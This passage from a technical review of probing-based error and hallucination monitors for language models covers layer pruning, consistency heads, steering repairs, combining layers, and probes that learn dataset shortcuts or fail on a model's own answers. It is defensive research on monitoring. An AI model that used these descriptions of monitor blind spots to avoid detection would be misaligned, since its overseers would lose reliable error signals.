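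These results do not show that the deep layers are unused. When Gromov and colleagues simply cut the deepest layers of Llama-2-70B, except the last, accuracy dropped quickly toward chance. Fine-tuning then restored most of it, which shows only that a model can learn to do without those layers. The effect also depends on the task. Llama-2-70B got worse at GSM8K and at HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, as soon as they removed any layers. MMLU accuracy stayed flat even when the model wrote out its reasoning first, so long answers alone do not explain the decline.

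The Qwen models tolerated the least pruning, and their probes peaked deeper than Llama's in the layer sweeps described earlier. These results may be related, but Gromov and colleagues tested an older generation of Qwen, and they attribute its sensitivity to pruning to an unusual similarity among some of its shallow layers.

### Composing new results or refining old ones

A deep layer might matter because it builds on the results of the layers before it, or because it adjusts the final probabilities on its own. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tried to tell these apart in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much every later layer changed what it wrote:

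change at layer l = ‖w(l) − w′(l)‖ / ‖w(l)‖,

where w(l) is the layer's normal contribution and w′(l) is its contribution after the skip. They took the largest change over all tokens of ten GSM8K problems.

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the network substantially changed what later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half changed later layers little, but altered the output probabilities about as much. They then skipped layers only for the earlier tokens of a text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. They conclude that these layers mostly refine the prediction for the current token, each fairly independently of the others, and compute little that the model reuses.

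Harder problems did not push the work deeper. Csordás and colleagues summarized each set of problems with a depth score,

d = Σ l·e(l) / Σ e(l),

where e(l) is the effect of skipping layer l, so that d is the average layer number weighted by importance. It did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of steps needed to answer a factual question. They also trained linear maps from the states of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to those of a 14-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which supports the use of depth fractions to compare models.

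The evidence comes from only ten problems in the main experiments and twenty per difficulty level. "Refining" also understates what the late layers can do, because a small adjustment can change which answer the model gives when two have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40. This may be why removing deep layers immediately hurts arithmetic, even though those layers barely depend on each other. It is consistent with Halawi and colleagues' finding that late layers can overturn a right answer.

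Later studies mostly agree. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) applied the same approach to Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and found underused depth across sizes, training methods and tasks, though it describes its metrics as somewhat unstable. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) found some variation between models. In Llama 3.1 8B, later layers reused what intermediate layers had written. The range of layers whose removal disturbed later ones was broader in Qwen3-14B than in Qwen3-4B. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found a similar pattern in a 15-billion-parameter protein model, where skipping a large share of the layers in the second half had little effect on the layers that followed.

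### Where a model checks a sum

Bertolazzi and colleagues studied error detection rather than ordinary prediction. They asked four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters to judge whether short solutions, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", were valid. A model got credit for a pair only if it judged both the wrong version and the corrected version correctly. Qwen2.5-1.5B did so for 60.5% of the pairs and its mathematics-trained counterpart for 99.0%.

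Patching every connection in a network would take too many runs, so they estimated each effect from a gradient:

effect ≈ |(z_clean − z_corrupted) · ∂P/∂z|,

where z is the activation and P is the gap between the model's scores for "valid" and "invalid". They kept the connections with the largest estimates until the reduced network reproduced the full model's gap. It took 100 to 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total. Most of them sat in the middle layers, at the token of the final answer.

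Many attention heads in these layers attend strongly from a digit of the final answer to the corresponding digit of the sum's result when the two agree. Bertolazzi and colleagues call them consistency heads. If the models check solutions by comparing written numbers, they should miss an error that appears in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". All four models usually missed such errors, even though they could complete the sum correctly every time. Their accuracy was 12.4% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 3.4% for its mathematics version and 41.0% for Phi-3, the highest of the four.

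The connections that compute the sum lay mainly in higher layers than the check, and linear probes could read the correct result only there. Phi-3 was a partial exception, because probes could already read the result fairly well in its middle layers. Phi-3 also detected the most consistent errors, which fits the proposed explanation that the check usually runs before the result is ready.

Two interventions support this account, though each has a weakness. Bertolazzi and colleagues copied the attention patterns of two to six consistency heads from a run with an inconsistent error, which made the models much better at rejecting consistent errors. But they multiplied the copied patterns by 3.1 to 3.4, which takes attention well outside its normal range and leaves the test open to the spoofing objection. They also took Qwen2.5-1.5B's state at layer 22, where the result is readable, and added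 it at layer 1 of the next token. Accuracy on consistent errors rose by about 81 points, with no marked loss on inconsistent ones, so the check can evidently use the right result if it is available early enough. But the transplanted state also passes through some twenty layers a second time, so part of the gain may come from extra computation.

A probe on the middle layers could have the same blind spot. If every error in its training data contradicts a number elsewhere in the text, the probe may learn to detect disagreement between numbers and miss any error that the text repeats consistently.

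### Right answers that the model holds but does not give

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) studied what they call procedural hallucinations, in which a model fails to report a value stated in the prompt. A prompt might set KEY1 to "apple", then KEY2 to "banana", with filler text after each, and ask for KEY1. The filler repeated the wrong word twelve times to make that answer more likely. In a second task, the prompt assigned several values to one key in turn and asked for the first. There were about 50 candidate words, so chance accuracy was 0.02.

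They trained linear probes to name the right word and scored them only on trials where Qwen2.5-3B had answered with a wrong candidate:

| Task and filler length | Model's accuracy, all trials | Probe at input | Probe at layer 18 | Probe at final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys, 256 tokens | 0.200 | 0.019 | 0.083 | 0.739 |
| Two keys, 512 tokens | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.029 | 0.390 |
| One key reassigned, 256 tokens | 0.069 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.354 |
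| One key reassigned, 512 tokens | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.124 |

The 0.739 was measured in the easiest setting, on roughly 200 test trials. But even the weakest final-layer result is six times chance, so the final state often holds the right word in a form a linear reader can extract. The output matrix is also a linear reader, yet it ranks the wrong word higher. Because Karim and colleagues probed only three depths, the signal could have become readable anywhere between layer 18 and the end.

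They describe such errors as information that is present but not used, and they estimate the used part with Fano's inequality. If V is the right word, Y is the model's choice among M candidates, ε is its error rate and h(ε) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ε, then

I(V;Y) ≥ log M − h(ε) − ε log(M − 1).

In the easiest setting, the model's top candidate was right 25.5% of the time, which gives at least 0.45 nats out of a possible 3.91. The same expression gives 2.32 for the probe, but Karim and colleagues treat that figure as only a rough indication because it covers just the error trials. Another problem with the comparison is that the inequality sets only a minimum for the model. A model that always output "pear" when the answer was "apple", and a different fixed wrong word for each other answer, would never be right, but its output would always identify the right answer.

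Karim and colleagues also used patching to find the components responsible. The clean runs had random filler, and the corrupted runs had filler that repeated the wrong word. If m is the right word's lead over the wrong one, the share of the lead that a patch restores is (m_patched − m_corrupted)/(m_clean − m_corrupted). In the last layer of Gemma-2-2b-it, patching attention restored 0.36 of the lead, while patching the feed-forward block gave −0.19. They conclude from results like these that late attention restores the right word and late feed-forward blocks corrupt it. But in the last layer of a Llama model, both patches helped, and several late attention layers in all three models had effects near or below zero. The reported patches also cover only the last eight layers of each model, so an earlier cause remains possible.

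### Repairing an answer from a probe's reading

If the right answer is readable in the state, a monitor might do more than flag an error. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, tested this on a similar task. Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight action words, added 64 random tokens, and asked for the action word paired with one of the nouns. They drew new pairs for every prompt, so the model could not rely on facts from its training. For each of 16 models, they trained probes on a third of the trials, chose the layer on another third, and reported results on the rest.

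On trials that a model got wrong, the probe's accuracy in naming the right word was 0.196 above the 0.125 expected from picking one of the eight words at random (95% interval 0.101 to 0.296). The median accuracy was 0.29, so in most models the probe failed to name the right word on most errors. The chosen layers were between 0.49 and 0.92 of the way through the network. As a control, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list of pairs fixed and changed only the noun in the question. The probe's answer changed to match in 15 of the 16 models, which could not have happened if the probe detected only which words were present.

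Disagreement between the probe and the output was more useful for detecting errors than the probe's confidence alone. A score equal to the probe's confidence when the two agree, and to the negative of that confidence when they differ, had an AUROC 0.079 higher than the model's own confidence. The gain over the entropy of the model's output probabilities was only 0.025, with an interval that included zero, so the probe may add little for a designer who already has those probabilities.

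To repair answers, they steered the state at one layer. From the training trials they computed the average state μ for each answer word. When the probe and the output disagreed, they changed the state h to

h + 0.5·‖h‖·u,

where u is the unit vector pointing from the average state for the model's answer to the average state for the probe's answer. When the two agreed, they changed nothing. This experiment used six pairs and 256 filler tokens. Accuracy rose in all eight models they tried, by 0.168 on average. The table shows six of them, with the share of wrong answers that each direction repaired:

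| Model, layer | Accuracy before → after | Probe's answer | Random direction | Correct answer | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, 12 of 24 | 0.323 → 0.752 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| OLMo-2-7B, 22 of 32 | 0.487 → 0.760 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 22 of 28 | 0.360 → 0.472 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 24 of 28 | 0.320 → 0.415 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
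| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, 14 of 32 | 0.247 → 0.287 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 42 of 48 | 0.890 → 0.897 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The random vectors had the same length as the real ones, so their low scores show that the direction of the push matters, not just its size. Steering toward the known correct answer shows how many errors a perfect probe could repair at the chosen layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correct direction repaired 94% of errors, so the probe was the limit. It repaired only 18% in DeepSeek-Coder, where the limit was the layer. The same problem appeared in a second implementation, which tested four small models outside the Pythia family. With one fixed layer and steering strength, the correct direction repaired only 13% to 38% of their errors, although probes could decode the right answer for about half of those errors or more.

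A successful repair does not prove that the model had not been using the signal. The average state for a word may include a component that promotes the word directly. If so, steering adds a new push toward the answer without fixing the faulty retrieval. To check their code, Ravulapalli and colleagues added the correct word's output direction at the last block, and this direct push repaired 99% to 100% of errors. They also found that the output is at least as sensitive to the relevant direction on wrong trials as on right ones. The right answer may therefore affect the output every time but sometimes be outweighed by a stronger competing answer, a possibility that the description "present but not used" leaves out.

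The repairs may not extend to other kinds of error. Ravulapalli and colleagues note that Roy and colleagues could detect hallucinations with probes but could not correct them by steering. Those experiments used different tasks, layers and directions, so the results do not conflict. A prompt that lists the answer also favors repair, whereas the answer to a trivia question is not in the prompt and the model may never have learned it.

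### Why an important layer may be a poor place for a probe

A probe at a given layer reads everything left in the residual stream by the layers up to that point, while ablating the layer by skipping it removes only what that layer adds. This is probably a large part of why the layer sweeps show long plateaus, since a layer can pass on an error signal it did not help produce. A designer can therefore place a probe at a layer whose removal would hardly change the output.

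A layer can also be essential to the model but a bad place to detect errors. Lad and colleagues found that models cannot do without their first layer, but Sun and colleagues' detectors for upcoming arithmetic mistakes performed near chance in the early layers. Those layers produce information the model needs for its answer before any mistake exists to detect. An ablation curve is therefore a poor guide to where a probe will work.

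A monitor does not have to use the same signal as the model. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' experiments, models missed most of the repeated errors, but linear probes in the upper layers decoded the correct sum almost perfectly on the same kind of prompt. A monitor that compared the decoded sum with the number in the text could catch errors that the model's own check misses.

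## Combining layers, tested on familiar data

The residual stream carries an error signal from layer to layer, so a monitor can read the same signal at many depths. Each reading also contains noise, some of which differs between layers, so a monitor that combines several readings may do better than one that reads a single layer. Researchers have tried combinations ranging from a plain average to a small transformer. Most of their tests are in-distribution, meaning the training and test examples come from the same dataset.

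### Ways to combine layers

The simplest method is to train a separate probe at each layer and average the scores. The scores can be probabilities or logits, which are the values w·h + b that the function σ turns into probabilities. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) averages the logits of every layer. Lee and colleagues, discussed earlier, also propose LayerMix, which averages probabilities over a band of five layers. *Telling FIBS* (2026) starts with six layers and drops any whose probe has an average training loss of 0.6 or more. A constant guess would have a loss of about 0.69 on the paper's data, so the rule removes only probes that have learned almost nothing, and all six layers passed. The axial probes in the same paper read the layers jointly instead. *EnsemHalDet* (2026), built for models that process images, trains a detector for each layer and each attention head, then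 combines them all.

A second training step can set how much each layer counts. *MultiHaluDet* (2026), for example, multiplies each layer's features by a learned weight before a small transformer combines them. Another option is to join the states of all layers end to end and train one probe on the result. With 32 layers of width 4,096, the joined vector has 131,072 entries.

Cross-layer attention probing, or CLAP, treats a network's layers like tokens in a text. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues use one shared matrix to shrink each layer's state from 4,096 numbers to 128. One or two transformer layers then mix these states, and a linear classifier makes its prediction from an extra token at the start of the sequence. Because the mixing uses attention, the weight on each layer can vary between examples.

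*ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures how each layer changes the state instead of reading the state itself. It reduces each layer's change to one number and feeds the list to a small neural network.

### How many parameters each method fits

| Monitor for 32 layers of width 4,096 | What training fits | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 4,096 weights and a constant | 4,097 |
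| Average over a band of five layers | 5 probes | 20,485 |
| Average over all layers | 32 probes | 131,104 |
| Learned weights on all layers' scores | 32 probes and 32 weights | 131,136 |
| Linear probe on the joined states | 131,072 weights and a constant | 131,073 |
| CLAP | Shared matrix, one or two transformer layers, classifier | 0.8 to 1.1 million |
| ICR Probe | Network with layers of 128, 64, 32 and 1 units | 14,593 |

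Suresh and colleagues give two parameter counts for CLAP with one transformer layer, 862,000 and 826,000. The smaller count fits better with their 1.1 million for two layers, since the shared matrix alone has 524,288 entries.

The counts don't fully reflect how easily a method can overfit. An average of linear logits is a linear function of the joined states, so the average over all layers and the probe on the joined states can represent the same monitors. But averaging fits each layer's weights separately. Fitting the probe on the joined states can give layer 14 a large positive weight and layer 15 a large negative one, which makes the probe respond to small differences between neighboring layers that may be noise.

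### What averaging can gain

Suppose that m layers produce scores with the same gap d between errors and non-errors and the same spread σ within each class. Each layer then has an SNR of s = d/σ. Suppose also that the scores of any two layers have a correlation of ρ within each class. Averaging leaves the gap at d. The sum of the scores has m variance terms and m(m − 1) covariance terms, so the variance of the average is

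(1/m²) · [mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] = σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

Dividing the gap by the square root of this variance gives

SNR = s / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

If the layers' noise were independent (ρ = 0), the SNR would grow with the square root of m. If all layers made identical errors (ρ = 1), averaging would gain nothing. Layers of one network process the same text and pass most of their contents along, so a fairly high correlation is realistic. For s = 1.5 and ρ = 0.8, the formula gives these values, with AUROC calculated under the Gaussian assumption as before:

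| Layers averaged | SNR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.856 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 0.868 |
| 8 | 1.65 | 0.879 |
| 32 | 1.67 | 0.881 |
| No limit | 1.68 | 0.882 |

Combining eight layers gives about nine tenths of the gain from combining 32. Beyond eight, adding layers barely helps because the noise that all layers share limits the gain.

The formula assumes equally good layers, and a weak layer can make the average worse. For two layers with the same spread and SNRs of s₁ and s₂, the average has an SNR of (s₁ + s₂)/√(2(1 + ρ)). This exceeds s₁ only if

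s₂/s₁ > √(2(1 + ρ)) − 1.

At ρ = 0.8 the threshold is 0.90, so adding a second layer to one with an AUROC of 0.856 helps only if the second layer's own AUROC is above 0.829.

### Averaging every layer

A new detector often changes both which layers it reads and how it combines them, so it is hard to tell which change caused any improvement. Guo and colleagues tested the two choices separately. They trained one set of probes and kept the scores fixed while they varied the number of layers in a plain average. In a separate comparison, they tested the plain average of all layers against a learned weighting.

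Guo and colleagues ran their main comparison on six models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and three datasets of statements labeled true or false, for 18 conditions in total. The probes read the last token of a prompt containing the statement. At each layer, they trained a separate probe on each attention head's output and kept the head whose probe had the highest AUROC on the training data. They repeated this on three random resamples of the training data and averaged the logits.

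The single-layer baseline uses the layer with the highest SNR on the training data. The table shows AUROC averaged over the six models, and one point is 0.01 AUROC.

| Dataset | Selected single layer | Plain average of all layers | Learned weights | Gain of plain average over single layer, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval2 | 0.813 | 0.831 | 0.831 | 1.22–2.24 |
| TrueFalse | 0.967 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.55–1.03 |
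| HELM | 0.844 | 0.885 | 0.883 | 3.16–5.15 |

The plain average did better than the selected layer in all 18 conditions, by 0.55 to 5.15 points. Poor layer selection explains some of this. On HELM, for instance, the selection procedure chose a different layer of Qwen2.5-7B in each of the five data divisions. But the average also did better where the procedure chose the same layer every time.

Guo and colleagues varied the number of layers for three of the models. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, AUROC rose as the number of evenly spaced layers increased from two to eight, then changed little, as the formula predicts. The average over all layers also did better than the average over either half of the network.

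Their estimates of how much noise the layers share imply a typical correlation of about 0.4 to 0.6. With ρ = 0.5, averaging 32 equally good layers should raise the SNR by 39% over a typical layer. The measured increases were 3% to 27%, but smaller gains are expected here because the average was compared with the layer that looked best in training.

All 18 conditions use statements that someone else supplied. Guo and colleagues also tried the plain average on the models' own answers to TruthfulQA, reading the state before the answer began. It reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.81 and outperformed five other detectors on five of the six models. Those detectors differ from it in many ways, so the comparison does not show how much the averaging contributed.

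### Why learned weights add so little

The learned weights come from Fisher's linear discriminant, a 1936 method that finds the weighted sum with the highest SNR. If d is the list of the layers' gaps and Σ is the table of variances and covariances within each class, the best weights are Σ⁻¹d. This gives more weight to layers that separate the classes well, and it can subtract one layer from another to cancel shared noise.

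Across the 18 conditions, the learned weights never differed from the plain average by more than 0.72 points of AUROC, and on average they did slightly worse. To explain this, Guo and colleagues split the layers' scores into their average and the differences between layers. They proved that the best possible SNR, divided by the SNR of the plain average, is a ratio R with

R² = χ² + (1 − t)²/(1 − θ).

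Here χ² is the squared SNR of the differences divided by the squared SNR of the average. The differences can also predict part of the average's noise, and the weights can subtract that part. This subtraction removes a share θ of the noise variance, but also a share t of the useful gap.

For Llama-3.1-8B on HELM, χ is 0.611, θ is 0.366 and t is 0.329. Subtracting the predictable noise removes 37% of the noise variance but also 33% of the gap. The formula gives R² = 0.373 + 0.710 = 1.083, so the best weights raise the SNR by only 4%. The increase would have been 40% if the subtraction had left the gap unchanged. Differences between layers contain information about errors, but most of it is already in the average.

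Learning the weights also has a drawback, because Σ has many separate entries to estimate (528 for 32 layers). Guo and colleagues cut the data for fitting the weights to a sixteenth and left the probes unchanged. The learned weights then scored below the plain average in every condition, by 0.2 to 9.2 points. The gap was largest for Qwen2.5-32B on HELM, with 64 layers, 2,080 entries and only about 75 examples of the rarer class.

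Shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariances toward zero, fixed this problem. With the best amount of shrinkage, the learned weights matched or slightly exceeded the plain average even on a sixteenth of the data. Guo and colleagues chose that amount using the test scores, so the result is a best case. With all the data, the same procedure gained 0.24 points on average and 0.79 at most. Learned weights are therefore safe with enough shrinkage, but they improve results only slightly on familiar data. They may also give more influence to layers where a shortcut is easy to read, which would raise in-distribution scores.

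The plain average does give better probes some extra weight, because a probe that separates the classes well tends to produce larger logits. Rescaling every layer's logits to the same spread removes this weighting. Doing so lowered AUROC by up to 1.14 points on TrueFalse but made little difference on the other two datasets.

### Averaging a band of layers

Lee and colleagues obtained a different ranking. They used three models of seven to eight billion parameters and three datasets of supplied answers, some factual and some not. LayerMix scores every layer by cross-validation within the training data. It then keeps the five layers with the highest AUROC, trains a probe on the full hidden state of each, and averages the five probabilities. The chosen layers are usually adjacent, such as layers 17 to 21 of Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA.

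| Monitor | TruthfulQA | HaluEval dialogue | FaithDial | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band of five layers (LayerMix) | 0.942 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| Best single layer, chosen with hindsight | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| All layers, plain average | 0.916 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.944 |
| Middle layer | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| CLAP | 0.896 | 0.953 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| Last layer | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.918 |

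The band scored only 0.002 higher than the best single layer, a tiny lead, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, but using it means a designer does not have to know the best layer in advance. The band matched or exceeded the best layer in 72 of 75 further tests on 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Its exact width hardly matters, since bands of three to ten layers all scored between 0.952 and 0.954.

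The band scored 0.013 higher than the fixed middle layer. Lee and colleagues calculate that this means 15% to 20% fewer false flags at a threshold that catches 90% of errors. Choosing the layers and training the probes added about 35 seconds for 5,000 examples.

Nearly all of the deficit from averaging every layer comes from TruthfulQA. On FaithDial, the average over all layers had the highest score in the table. The early layers explain the difference. A probe a quarter of the way through the network scored 0.855 on TruthfulQA, but 0.941 and 0.934 on the other two datasets. Its SNR was 68% of the best layer's on TruthfulQA and about 89% on the others. If ρ is about 0.8, a layer needs roughly 90% to be worth adding. Early layers would then lower the average's score on TruthfulQA and do little harm elsewhere, which fits the results.

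### Why the two studies rank all layers differently

| | HalluTracer | LayerMix |
|---|---|---|
| Input from each layer | Output of one attention head | Full hidden state |
| Regularization setting C | 1 | 0.001 |
| Data in the main comparison | True and false statements | Factual and hallucinated answers |
| Single-layer rival | Highest SNR on training data | Highest AUROC with hindsight |
| Scores averaged | Logits | Probabilities |

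The two papers differ most in the inputs their monitors use. In Llama-3.1-8B, one attention head produces 128 numbers, while the full state has 4,096. Guo and colleagues' single-layer comparison monitor therefore received only a small part of its layer, and averaging over 32 layers gave the monitor 32 times as many numbers. Each layer also computes its own head outputs, whereas the full state at layer 15 contains most of what was in the state at layer 14. Monitors that read full states at neighboring layers should therefore make more similar errors, so averaging should remove less noise. Neither paper measures how correlated the errors are for both kinds of input, so this explanation remains untested.

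Guo and colleagues repeated their plain average with full hidden states. The scores changed by at most 0.5 points on HaluEval2 and TrueFalse but rose by 1.8 to 2.3 points on HELM. Averaging had also helped most on HELM, so some of that gain may have made up for the narrow input. They did not repeat the single-layer comparison with full states, which would have shown whether this was so.

Regularization, which penalizes large weights, can remove some of the same noise as averaging layers. In Lee and colleagues' tests on instruction-tuned models, strengthening the penalty by lowering C from 1 to 0.001 raised the best single layer's AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957. Averaging a band of layers then added only 0.003. A designer who sees a large gain from averaging should therefore check whether a stronger penalty on one layer would have achieved it.

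The results also depend on which single layer the average is compared with. Guo and colleagues chose theirs by training scores, apparently from the same examples that had trained the probes, which favors layers that overfit. Lee and colleagues used a layer that nobody could have picked beforehand. Their average over all layers also scored 0.003 higher than the fixed middle layer, a more realistic comparison. Both studies support some averaging. Including every layer is safe when the early layers are nearly as good as the middle ones, and cross-validation on the training data can show whether they are.

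### Whether attention across layers does better

Suresh and colleagues tested CLAP on five models with two to eight billion parameters, using the models' own answers to trivia, web search and yes-or-no reasoning questions. CLAP's average score across the datasets was 0.1 to 2.5 points higher than that of a linear probe on the last layer. However, the last layer is a weak baseline, and in Lee and colleagues' study it scored 3.4 points below the best layer.

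A further experiment on Llama-7B suggests that attention was not the source of CLAP's advantage. Suresh and colleagues compared CLAP with simpler monitors that also read every layer:

| Monitor | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Largest value of each entry across layers | 0.774 | 0.829 |
| Joined states, each shortened to 128 numbers | 0.827 | 0.870 |
| Joined states at full length | 0.831 | 0.871 |
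| CLAP, one transformer layer | 0.818 | 0.858 |
| CLAP, two transformer layers | 0.820 | 0.866 |

On familiar data, joining the states worked slightly better than attending to them. But Lee and colleagues' probe on three joined layers scored 0.870, while their probe on the middle layer alone, which was one of the three, scored 0.941. The joined vector contains everything the middle layer does, so the loss must come from how the probe was fitted. CLAP scored 0.928 in their study, but it had less data to learn from, because they trained it with three-fold cross-validation and their own probes with five-fold.

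A larger experiment seems at first to favor complex monitors. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, collected about 15,000 answers by Llama-2-7B to questions about short passages, some of which the passage could not answer. They saved the states of all 32 layers for up to 96 generated tokens, or about 12.6 million numbers per answer. A second language model judged whether the passage supported each answer. They then trained five monitors and scored them on 5,000 separate answers:

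| Monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average all states over layers and tokens, then classify | 0.744 |
| Average over tokens, score each layer, add the scores | 0.807 |
| Attention across layers at each token, with a learned filter | 0.829 |
| Attention over every pair of layer and token | 0.849 |
| Attention over tokens within each layer, then over layers | 0.858 |

The gap between the first two monitors shows a cost of averaging states before classifying them, which discards the differences between layers. HalluTracer and LayerMix avoid this by averaging scores instead. The three attention monitors gained another 2 to 5 points, but they also read the tokens separately, while the first two averaged them together. Averaging over tokens can obscure the few that carry the answer, as in Kaplan's arithmetic example. The attention monitors' advantage may therefore come from how they read tokens and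 have little to do with layers. A linear probe on one layer at a well-chosen token would have helped distinguish the two explanations, but Salehmohamed and colleagues did not include one.

Computing time matters little in choosing among these designs. Generating an answer took 4.3 seconds, and the slowest of the five monitors added less than 7 milliseconds. The amount of labeled data limits a complex monitor more than computing time does.

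### Reading the change between layers

Zhang and colleagues' ICR score measures whether a layer's update to the state follows its attention. At each layer and token, they compare two distributions over the tokens in the context. The first comes from the layer's attention scores, averaged over heads. For the second, they take the total change Δh that the layer makes to the state and measure how far it points toward each token's state h_j:

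p_j = Δh·h_j / ‖h_j‖.

Softmax turns these values into probabilities. The ICR score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is the average of each one's KL divergence from their midpoint. A low score suggests that attention drove the update, and a high score suggests the feed-forward block contributed more. Averaging the scores over tokens gives one number per layer.

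This reduces more than 100,000 numbers per token to 32 per answer, yet those 32 predicted errors fairly well. Across four datasets and three models, the ICR Probe scored between 0.733 and 0.844 and outperformed all five rival detectors in ten of the twelve combinations. In the other two, both on TriviaQA, it scored lower than SAPLMA, a neural network that reads the hidden state at one layer.

Zhang and colleagues also removed a third of the layers at a time from the monitor's input for Gemma-2. Removing the middle layers caused the largest drops on three datasets, between 6 and 10 points. On HaluEval, removing the deep layers caused a larger drop, lowering AUROC from 0.844 to 0.729. The middle layers were therefore usually the most useful, but the other layers contained information they lacked.

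In Lee and colleagues' comparison, the ICR Probe averaged only 0.578. They point out that it was designed for text the model is generating, whereas their datasets supplied the answers. The result is so a poor basis for ranking the probe against the other monitors, but it is a reason to test change-based monitors in the setting where they will run.

### Outside the training dataset

The same papers also tested some monitors on datasets they weren't trained on. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the ICR Probe lost 8.6% of its AUROC on average, while SAPLMA lost 10.2%. Suresh and colleagues tested CLAP on twenty pairs of different datasets. Its AUROC was 1.3% to 5.9% higher than a majority vote across all layers' probes. Compared with the single layer that had done best in training, CLAP ranged from 1.6% worse to 3.6% better, depending on the model. Some scores were very low. A CLAP monitor trained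 on trivia answers from Llama-7B scored 0.574 on questions about cities and countries, and the joined states scored 0.575.

To find the reason, Lee and colleagues tested the mean-shift direction, the line between the average true and false states along which they had measured the SNR. When they removed this direction from the states, a linear probe's score fell from 0.928 to 0.499, and they conclude that detection depends on that direction.

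The fall to chance is weak evidence for that conclusion, because it would happen with any labels and any data. Removing the line between two averages makes them equal, and the training loss of a logistic probe is then lowest with all its weights at zero, so the probe can only guess. Better evidence for a simple signal is that a neural network with 256 hidden units never differed from the linear probe by more than 0.002.

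The direction also changed almost completely from one dataset to another. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Between datasets, the cosine averaged about 0.12, compared with 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA that covered different topics. Lee and colleagues infer that different kinds of hallucination have different directions. But the directions could also differ because each dataset has its own style of wrong answer. Their control, the TruthfulQA split, can't rule this out because both halves share one style.

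The probes transferred poorly between datasets. Lee and colleagues trained single-layer probes for Mistral-7B on one dataset, then adapted them to another using 500 labeled examples from it. Their average AUROC was 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

A small pilot on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept the TruthfulQA questions and changed only who wrote the answers. On supplied answers, the best single-layer probe scored 0.943. When Lee and colleagues applied the mean-shift direction from those answers to 817 answers the model had generated, the AUROC was 0.477, slightly below chance. The cosine between the directions for supplied and generated answers was −0.095. The pilot tested one direction and no combination of layers, so we don't know whether averaging would have helped. But it does show that a direction can score above 0.94 on supplied answers and still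 fail to detect a model's own mistakes.

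## How a monitor that reads more layers can learn shortcuts

Lee and colleagues' direction worked on supplied answers but failed on the model's own, as would happen if it relied on a shortcut. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training dataset but not in general, such as topic, wording or answer length. If the invented answers in a dataset tend to be long, a probe can score well by measuring length. Each extra layer gives a monitor another chance to find such a cue. It can also combine two layers to detect a cue that isn't clear in either one alone.

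### Different layers hold different cues

Some cues are already in the input text. In *Probe, Don't Prompt* (2026), probes that identify the source named in a query did better on the first layers than on the middle ones, probably because the name is written in the query.

Other cues reach the token that a probe reads only in later layers. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained probes on the last prompt token of Qwen3-14B to distinguish three kinds of reasoning. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32 of 40. But each kind of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so a probe that only recognized the benchmark would also have scored 100%.

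To test this explanation, Sahoo and colleagues removed everything in the states that a linear model could predict from the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy then fell to chance. This is weak evidence, because the benchmark's identity is the label here, so removing it leaves a linear probe nothing to find. The rise in accuracy with depth is more informative, because it means that whatever distinguished the benchmarks was easiest to read late in the network.

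Information about a text's wording changes less regularly across layers. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes at every layer to identify the input token from its hidden state. This was easy in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle of the network. It then became easier again, though not as easy as at the start, and got harder near the output.

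Another experiment tested whether shared words make two states similar even when the meanings differ. Each test item had a sentence, a paraphrase and a distractor that reused most of the words but changed the meaning, for example by giving an object a different color. A layer passed if the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Failures occurred at all depths, but they were most common around the middle, where the exact token was hardest to decode, and less common in later layers. Even models trained specifically to judge similarity of meaning often failed when only an attribute or a relation had changed.

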